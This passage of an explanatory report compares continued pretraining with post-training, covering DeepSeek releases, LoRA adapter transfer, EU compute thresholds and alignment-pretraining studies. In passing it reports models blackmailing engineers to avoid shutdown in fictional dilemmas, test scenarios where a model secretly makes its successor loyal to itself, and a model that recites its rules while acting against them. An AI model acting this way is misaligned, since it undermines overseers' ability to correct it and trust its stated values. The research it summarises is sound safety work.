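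This result counts against the third step of the argument. The base model's weights and design had both changed, but the same post-training strategy still produced an assistant that people liked about as much as the previous one. DeepSeek had made this easier by training on the same mixture of text as in the earlier long-document training, with a learning rate of 0.0000073, about a fortieth of the peak rate in Olmo 3's pretraining. Training on unfamiliar text at a higher rate might have had a different result.

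Similar ratings also don't show that the two assistants behave alike. People might like a blunt model and a chatty one equally often, and Harmon and colleagues found that a model can keep its average score while getting many questions wrong that it used to get right. DeepSeek's comparison doesn't separately test tone or refusals, so the bank in the example would still have to repeat its own tests.

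Repeating the post-training has also become expensive. DeepSeek's post-training budget for the final V3.2 was more than 10% of the cost of pretraining, compared with about 0.2% for the original V3. The continued pretraining used only 6.4% as many tokens as V3's original pretraining, so it probably cost less than the post-training it required.

### Whether old adapters and prompts still work

Many companies use LoRA to customise a model with a small add-on called an adapter. If the developer then changes the underlying model, each company has to decide whether to keep its old adapter or train a new one. The few direct tests of which option works better have had conflicting results.

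In *PortLLM*, Khan, Li and colleagues (2024) trained adapters for several tasks on Mistral 7B, an open base model, then trained the base model further on OpenOrca, a large collection of instructions and answers. The old adapters worked almost as well on the updated model as newly trained ones. The table shows accuracy after the further training.

| Task | No adapter | Old adapter | New adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
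| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 87.5% | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 82.9% | 96.1% | 96.2% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) | 75.1% | 89.2% | 89.9% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 15.2% | 41.3% | 35.0% |

The results were similar for Llama 3.1 8B and for a version of Mistral whose further training had updated all the weights directly. Khan and colleagues explain the results by pointing out that the difference between an old adapter and a new one is tiny compared with the whole model. This is weak support, because an adapter is also tiny compared with the whole model and can still raise a score by 26 points. Comparing the difference with the size of the adapter would be more informative.

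*ReLoRA* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found much more damage. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on biomedical papers, then Amazon reviews, then computer science papers, and finally news. After each stage, they tested an MMLU adapter that they had trained on the original model. The adapter always did worse than it had on the original model, but better than no adapter. It did best after the news stage, so the damage didn't simply grow with the amount of training. The researchers suggest that news may be closer to Llama's original pretraining data.

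In another test, after training on OpenOrca, the model scored 24.5% on MMLU without an adapter and 81.4% with a newly trained one. Adding the old adapter and the base model's changes together gave 52.4%, about half of the gain from the new adapter. The true loss may be smaller, because the paper's equations seem to count the base model's changes twice in this test.

Both teams used OpenOrca and Llama 3.1 8B, so neither the data nor the model fully explains the disagreement. Xu and colleagues used twice the learning rate for the further training and tested on harder tasks, including sorting documents into 20 topics. OpenOrca is also a poor substitute for raw text, since training on instructions and answers resembles supervised fine-tuning. The four-stage experiment more closely resembles continued pretraining, and in it the old adapter lost some of its value every time.

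Even a damaged adapter is a useful starting point for retraining. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Xu and colleagues took about 71 hours to train a new adapter to 91% accuracy. Starting from the old adapter took about 32 hours. Their method, which first searches for the best way to combine the old adapter with the base model's changes, took about 8. They estimate that retraining a company's 2,000 adapters at four hours each would take 8,000 GPU hours.

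A customer may no longer have the data to retrain its adapter for a new base model. Wang and Antognini (2024) note in *Trans-LoRA* that a cloud provider may not be allowed to store its clients' training data, so they transfer adapters using synthetic data instead. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) proposes a way to transfer them without any data or training. Both methods are for moving an adapter to a different model, which is harder than moving it to an updated version of the same model.

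Apple tied each adapter for its devices' built-in model to particular versions of the operating system and told app developers to train one for every version of its toolkit. In June 2026, a developer asked about support for the next system in the Apple forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, and learned that Apple was dropping adapters from OS 27 onwards. Apple doesn't say in the thread how it had changed the underlying models, so the example shows how much work new versions make for customers but not whether continued pretraining was the cause.

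Neither Khan and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues tested written prompts. A prompt in plain English should carry over to a new model more easily than an adapter, since it doesn't depend on particular weights. But customers often word prompts to correct one model's habits, which a new model may not have. Kouremetis's strict prompt, for example, reduced cheating overall but increased it in a few models. Those were different models, not versions of one, so the result only suggests what might happen after continued pretraining.

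### Cases that don't fit

Post-training alone can change a model substantially, so continued pretraining is not what separates variants from updates. V3-0324 changed through post-training alone, yet its score on AIME, the school mathematics competition, rose from 39.6 to 59.4, and DeepSeek brought its Chinese writing style into line with R1's. The next release had both new post-training and 839 billion tokens of extra text, but its AIME score when answering directly was only another 6.9 points higher.

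On Aider, an independent programming test, the improvement is split more evenly between V3-0324 and V3.1. Willison reported 48.4% for a preview of the original V3 in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base* and later 55% for V3-0324. DeepSeek itself reports 68.4% for V3.1. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, V3.1 scored 66.0%, up from 45.4%, but DeepSeek credits post-training for the model's better use of tools. These scores can't show how much of V3.1's improvement came from the new text and how much from the new post-training.

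Reasoning training can change a model even more. The survey *DeepSeek* (2025) describes how the company made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model, without example answers. R1-Zero mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek made R1 from the same base by alternating supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Neither model needed new raw text, but R1 was a variant and not an update, because DeepSeek offered it alongside V3 and recommended V3 for simpler questions.

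DeepSeek also calls V3.2-Speciale a "variant". It differs from V3.2 only in its post-training, which used reasoning data alone and penalised long answers less. Speciale was an experiment in extended reasoning, so it had a different purpose from the general assistant.

At the other extreme, a developer might train a finished chat model on a small amount of text and skip the new post-training. The four-step argument wouldn't apply, because the model would start from its existing assistant behaviour. The results would still be hard to predict, and the amount of text is a poor guide to how much the behaviour will change. People's ratings of DeepSeek's model stayed nearly constant after DeepSeek added hundreds of billions of tokens, but Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lost 17 points on IFEval after training on a few thousand invented news passages.

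### The European Commission's test

Regulators also need to decide when a modified model counts as new. Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. In July 2025, the European Commission issued guidelines on when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on these duties.

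WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that the basic test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because that is hard to judge, the guidelines give an indicative threshold, which is met when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that a company whose modification meets the test has to document only its own changes. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and the Commission says each case needs its own assessment.

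V3.1 can serve as an example. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each weight the model uses. V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for any one token, so:

| Training | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pretraining | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| A third of that | | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Extra text for V3.1 | 839 billion | 1.9 × 10²³ |

An outside company that gave V3 the same amount of continued pretraining would reach only about a sixth of the threshold. The same training run could pass the threshold if the original developer had published too little to estimate the original computation. Freshfields explains that the threshold for a model without systemic risk would then be a third of 10²³ operations, or 3.3 × 10²². The run would use more than five times that amount.

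The law firm Orrick, in *EU Commission* (2025), reads the guidelines as treating any later development by the original provider as part of the same model's life, "never a new model". On that reading, DeepSeek's V3 and V3.1 are legally one model, even though DeepSeek gave V3.1 both new text and new post-training.

The compute threshold also applies equally to all kinds of training. Cursor used far more compute than the one-third threshold to turn Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2.5, however that compute was split between continued pretraining and reinforcement learning. But a short fine-tuning run can transform a model's behaviour while staying far below the threshold. In an experiment by Alssum and colleagues, fine-tuning a small model on school mathematics problems weakened its refusals.

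The Commission's basic test is whether the model's capabilities or the risk it poses have changed significantly, which is closer to what the bank needs to know. The compute threshold is easier to apply and may work well enough for deciding who writes the documentation, but it is a poor way to decide whether an assistant needs testing again.

### A difference of degree

In practice, a model becomes a variant when its developer gives it a separate role, or when it has changed so much that customers can't safely switch to it without new tests and adjustments. The second condition is a matter of degree, and a post-training update can meet it too. The kind of training doesn't determine whether a model is a variant or an update. V3-0324 and R1 came from the same base model without new raw text, but DeepSeek replaced V3 with V3-0324 and offered R1 beside it. V3.1 was trained on a lot of new text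 and still replaced its predecessors.

Continued pretraining makes large changes more likely. It changes the weights that old adapters were fitted to, and it usually forces the developer to repeat all of post-training, which can introduce further differences. A developer who only wants a warmer tone can avoid both problems by training the current assistant a little further, as Cursor does every few hours with Composer. Post-training is therefore the easier way to produce an update, but the developer still has to check that the result isn't a new variant.

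## Can behaviour be set before post-training instead?

A base model already has behavioural tendencies, because its training text describes people and machines behaving well and badly. Post-training may suppress these tendencies without removing them. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites work by Ji and colleagues in which further fine-tuning quickly erased behaviour from earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining was much harder to erase. If that is generally true, a developer who wants lasting refusals or a lasting character should start training for them before post-training.

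### Marking good and bad text

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Tomasz Korbak and colleagues argued for shaping behaviour during pretraining. In one of their methods, conditional training, developers use a reward model to score each piece of pretraining text and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The language model then trains on all the text with the usual next-token loss. When people use the model, the developer starts each prompt with the "good" marker.

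The markers show which answers are worse, which raw text normally can't do alone. A model trained on a forum archive full of rambling answers can learn to ramble after the bad marker and answer directly after the good one. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), reports that such models were usually about as capable as ordinary ones and wrote text that fitted people's preferences better, even under adversarial attack. Scoring the text takes little compute compared with pretraining, because the reward model can be much smaller than the model being trained.

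### What a model learns from text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on text about AI systems affects how a model behaves when told it is an AI system. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion of mid-training data, and varied only the material about AI. One model got the ordinary text. For another, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, which cut about 9% of the pretraining documents. Two more got the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

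The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, a model designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The researchers wrote synthetic documents about the situations in 2,671 of the questions and held back the other 1,503 to see whether the effect carried over. They then gave every model the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training, based on Olmo 3's. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last two rows are for models that were trained on the synthetic documents only in an extra billion tokens of continued pretraining at the end, half of which were replay.

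| Text about AI | Base model | After post-training | Base model, held-back questions | After post-training, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 34.9% | 39.6% | 29.2% |
| Mostly removed | 30.9% | 30.8% | 21.7% | 24.6% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 40.1% | 19.0% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 5.9% | 9.6% |
| Bad behaviour added at the end | 73.5% | 45.7% | 67.9% | 39.0% |
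| Good behaviour added at the end | 0.9% | 15.2% | 0.6% | 12.6% |

Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones. Before post-training, the model trained with good examples throughout was 35.5 points better than the ordinary model on the main questions. After post-training, it was 21.7 points better with no system prompt and 28.6 points better with the prompt "You are an AI assistant", so about 60% to 80% of the benefit remained.

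The last row is most relevant to the choice between continued pretraining and post-training. Training a finished base model on half a billion tokens of suitable documents almost eliminated misaligned choices, so raw text can evidently change behaviour when a developer selects it for that purpose. Post-training then brought the rate of misaligned choices back up to 15.2%. Tice and colleagues attribute such reversals to their safety data, which dealt mostly with misuse and toxic content rather than deception or power-seeking.

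A model trained on examples of bad behaviour throughout pretraining behaved better after post-training than the ordinary model did, while a model trained on them only at the end of pretraining still behaved worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to target in post-training, but they have no settled explanation.

Ordinary training can sometimes do nearly as well. On the same questions with no system prompt, the released OLMo 3 7B chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time and OLMo 2 7B 17.3%. Those models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the researchers' ordinary model was a weak baseline. Models in the test also answered by picking a letter, which is very different from carrying out a task with real tools. Fiction about virtuous AI characters helped much less than documents closely based on the test situations.

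There was little sign of an effect on tone. The base models differed only slightly on the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. Some differed in darker traits such as narcissism, but post-training removed most of those differences. Average scores on seven ability tests fell modestly, from 49% to between 45% and 47%, and IFEval scores stayed at 61% or 62%.

### Refusals learned in pretraining

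In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to harmful requests. They scored web documents for risk and had the moderately unsafe ones rewritten as safe text with more context. They turned the most unsafe ones into conversations in which an assistant refuses, and into educational articles about why the content is harmful. They then used the resulting text to pretrain SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion weights.

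To see which parts helped, they fine-tuned several versions on harmless school mathematics, the kind of training that had weakened refusals in Alssum and colleagues' experiments. The version pretrained on raw web text then complied with 38.8% of harmful requests. Adding the rewritten documents lowered this to 33.6%, and also adding the refusals and moral education lowered it to 20.0%. Although 20% is still high, the protection came from pretraining and remained after fine-tuning unrelated to safety.

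Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, asked in October whether another model could acquire this protection without repeating the pretraining. They used on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model corrects the student's own replies token by token. SafeLM was the teacher, and the student was SmolLM2, a model of the same size with ordinary pretraining. The student also trained on ordinary instructions and answers so that it would become a useful assistant. The loss was

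$$L = 0.7\,L_{\text{safety}} + 0.3\,L_{\text{instructions}}$$

where the first part is the KL divergence from the teacher on safety prompts and the second is the usual supervised loss. All the models in the table had some post-training for safety and instruction-following. The middle columns show average compliance with harmful requests before and after fine-tuning on school mathematics, and the last shows average accuracy on four tests of ability.

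| Model | Before | After | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2, post-training only | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| SmolLM2, on-policy distillation from SafeLM | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |
| SmolLM2, trained on SafeLM's own replies | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| SmolLM2, on-policy distillation from a post-trained teacher | 1.8% | 15.8% | 48.1% |

The student gained much of SafeLM's protection and kept its own abilities. When either the on-policy method or the safety-pretrained teacher was left out, the student was no better protected than after ordinary post-training. SafeLM itself is a poor assistant, scoring 26.6% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 5.3% on school mathematics.

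The method also worked on larger models from another family, though less well. After the mathematics training, Llama 3 8B complied with 11.9% of harmful requests if it had learned from SafeLM, compared with 16.7% after ordinary post-training alone. This advantage largely disappeared when a fifth or more of the fine-tuning data was harmful. SafeLM was much more robust in that test, so the students had learned its behaviour but not all of its robustness.

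These results partly weaken the argument for starting early. SafeLM needed special pretraining, but its students had ordinary pretraining and acquired their protection afterwards through distillation, a form of post-training. A developer could therefore do safety pretraining once, on a small model, and later pass some of the benefit to other models.

### Documents about the intended character

Several groups in 2026 trained models on descriptions of how they should behave before showing them examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, did this with synthetic documents about a model's specification. These include internal memos, research reports, blog posts and case studies, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better*. The documents explain how the model should behave and why.

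The explanation can affect what a model learns from later examples. Examples of an assistant recommending the cheapest suitable product could teach a model to care about saving people money or to dislike luxury, and these two values would lead to different advice about an expensive medical treatment. Li and colleagues found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on the specification in their documents. They also report that the method substantially reduced agentic misalignment (harmful actions by a model working on its own). *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the case that drew attention to this problem, in which models in fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

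*Constitutional midtraining* describes a larger experiment that trained models with 120 billion weights on the values in Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. It concludes that including this content mattered more than its order or structure, didn't reduce the models' abilities, and should complement safety post-training. According to *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), many recent studies have found that intervening before post-training can make alignment more robust.

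*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that behaviour can be set before post-training. The researchers invented a trading world in which the model decides which ship to send on a voyage. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. After general instruction tuning, they trained every model on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. They then tested the models on cases in which the two conflicted.

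The documents worked as intended at first. GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion weights, followed the charter 90% of the time after training on 190 million tokens of charter documents, and chose profit 92% of the time after training on profit documents. The researchers then replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. With those replacements, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose profit 46% of the time.

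In conversation, the charter model still recited the rules and said it preferred them to profit. A developer who only asked the model about its values would have missed the change. Tests that ask a model what it would do, such as those by Tice and colleagues, could miss this kind of change too.

In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples clearly favoured the charter but demonstrated only five of its seven rules. GLM-4.5-Air learned those five completely even without the charter documents. The documents raised how often it followed the other two from 19% to 53%. A model with 27 billion weights improved only from 26% to 37%. Some of the documents showed dispatchers applying those two rules, and the gains shrank when the researchers replaced these demonstrations with general descriptions.

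Reinforcement learning weakened the effect further. In a Gemma 4 model, the charter documents raised rule-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it often discussed the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, and then chose profit over following them.

Baines and colleagues acknowledge that leading developers may use better methods, and that some effects in Kutasov and colleagues' work lasted through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues' own results suggest that documents about character can help when the later examples are ambiguous, but can't be relied on to outweigh even a few bad examples.

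### Removing dangerous material

A developer can also leave out material that would teach a model something dangerous. Moonshot did this for Kimi K3.1 Pro because it planned to publish the model's weights, which would let anyone run and modify the model. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws as post-training grew. Moonshot traced this to security content in the mid-training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, and removed both while keeping general coding work.

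The removal therefore covered one stage before post-training and one within it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls the model a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so the company apparently didn't repeat the original pretraining. Whatever K3 had learned about security during that pretraining would have remained.

Moonshot measured the effect with recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to write an attack that could run arbitrary code. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, while the released model solved 81.0% and so failed twice as often.

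Refusal training would have made the model less likely to write such attacks but left most of the skill in place. Someone with the weights could then fine-tune the refusals away. Leaving out the data gives the model less of the skill in the first place, so an attacker would have to supply the missing training.

However, Moonshot removed only a small part of the capability. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Kimi K3 had solved just 33.3% of the tasks. Independent results in Franzen (2026), *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, also rose, from 41% for K3 to 64% for K3.1 Pro on a broad index of security skills. Writing an attack draws heavily on reading code, debugging and persistence, which Moonshot wanted to improve. Removal is imprecise when a dangerous skill consists mostly of useful skills like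 these.

Filtering pretraining data may work better for specific knowledge. Shang and colleagues tested a model from a project called Deep Ignorance, which had removed hazardous biology from the pretraining data. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the model's accuracy on questions about that biology rose only from 24.6% to 25.2%. Another model had learned the biology and then gone through a procedure meant to make it forget. The same mathematics training raised its accuracy from 28.1% to 36.3%, so the procedure had hidden some of the knowledge without erasing it. Deliberately training the models on the biology would be a harder test.

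Removing pretraining text is a less suitable way to change behaviour. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) warns that a model pretrained without unsafe text may be unable to handle unsafe requests. Tice and colleagues also found that removing text about AI left the model only 4 points better than the ordinary one after post-training.

### Changing a model after its release

Developers who prefer post-training can reply that these methods need planning before release, are slow to revise and still depend on post-training. Researchers have tested the last point most thoroughly. Every model in Tice and colleagues' final comparison had been post-trained, as had SafeLM when Shang and colleagues measured its refusals. In the trading experiments, later examples determined most of the behaviour, and a few wrong ones had more effect than the documents.

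Developers don't always have to plan the behaviour before pretraining starts. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from a billion tokens of continued pretraining on a finished base model, though they then had to post-train it. In their Gemma experiment, Baines and colleagues avoided this step by training the base model on the charter documents and adding the resulting change in weights to the released chat model. Jindal and colleagues had used a similar method to combine news training with chat behaviour.

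Shang and colleagues also applied distillation to a finished assistant that handles images, Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct. After fine-tuning on science questions, the version that had learned from SafeLM complied with 8.8% of harmful requests, while a version with ordinary safety training complied with 33.3%. These were all small research models, and none of the experiments tested whether an assistant already in use would behave as its users expected in other respects.

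There is less evidence on speed. One of Tice and colleagues' full pretraining runs took about 20,000 GPU hours, or roughly 36 GPU hours per billion tokens. At that rate, training on their late batch of documents would take about 36 GPU hours, and the supervised fine-tuning that followed, on about 4 billion tokens, would take about 145. Training on the documents need not be the slow step, although someone also has to generate and check them.

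None of these experiments trained a model on documents describing one set of values and later on a revised set meant to replace them. The closest evidence is the charter model that was post-trained on 164 examples to favour profit. Its choices reversed quickly, but its answers still endorsed the old rules. A developer who revises a character this way may end up with an assistant whose behaviour doesn't match the policy it describes.
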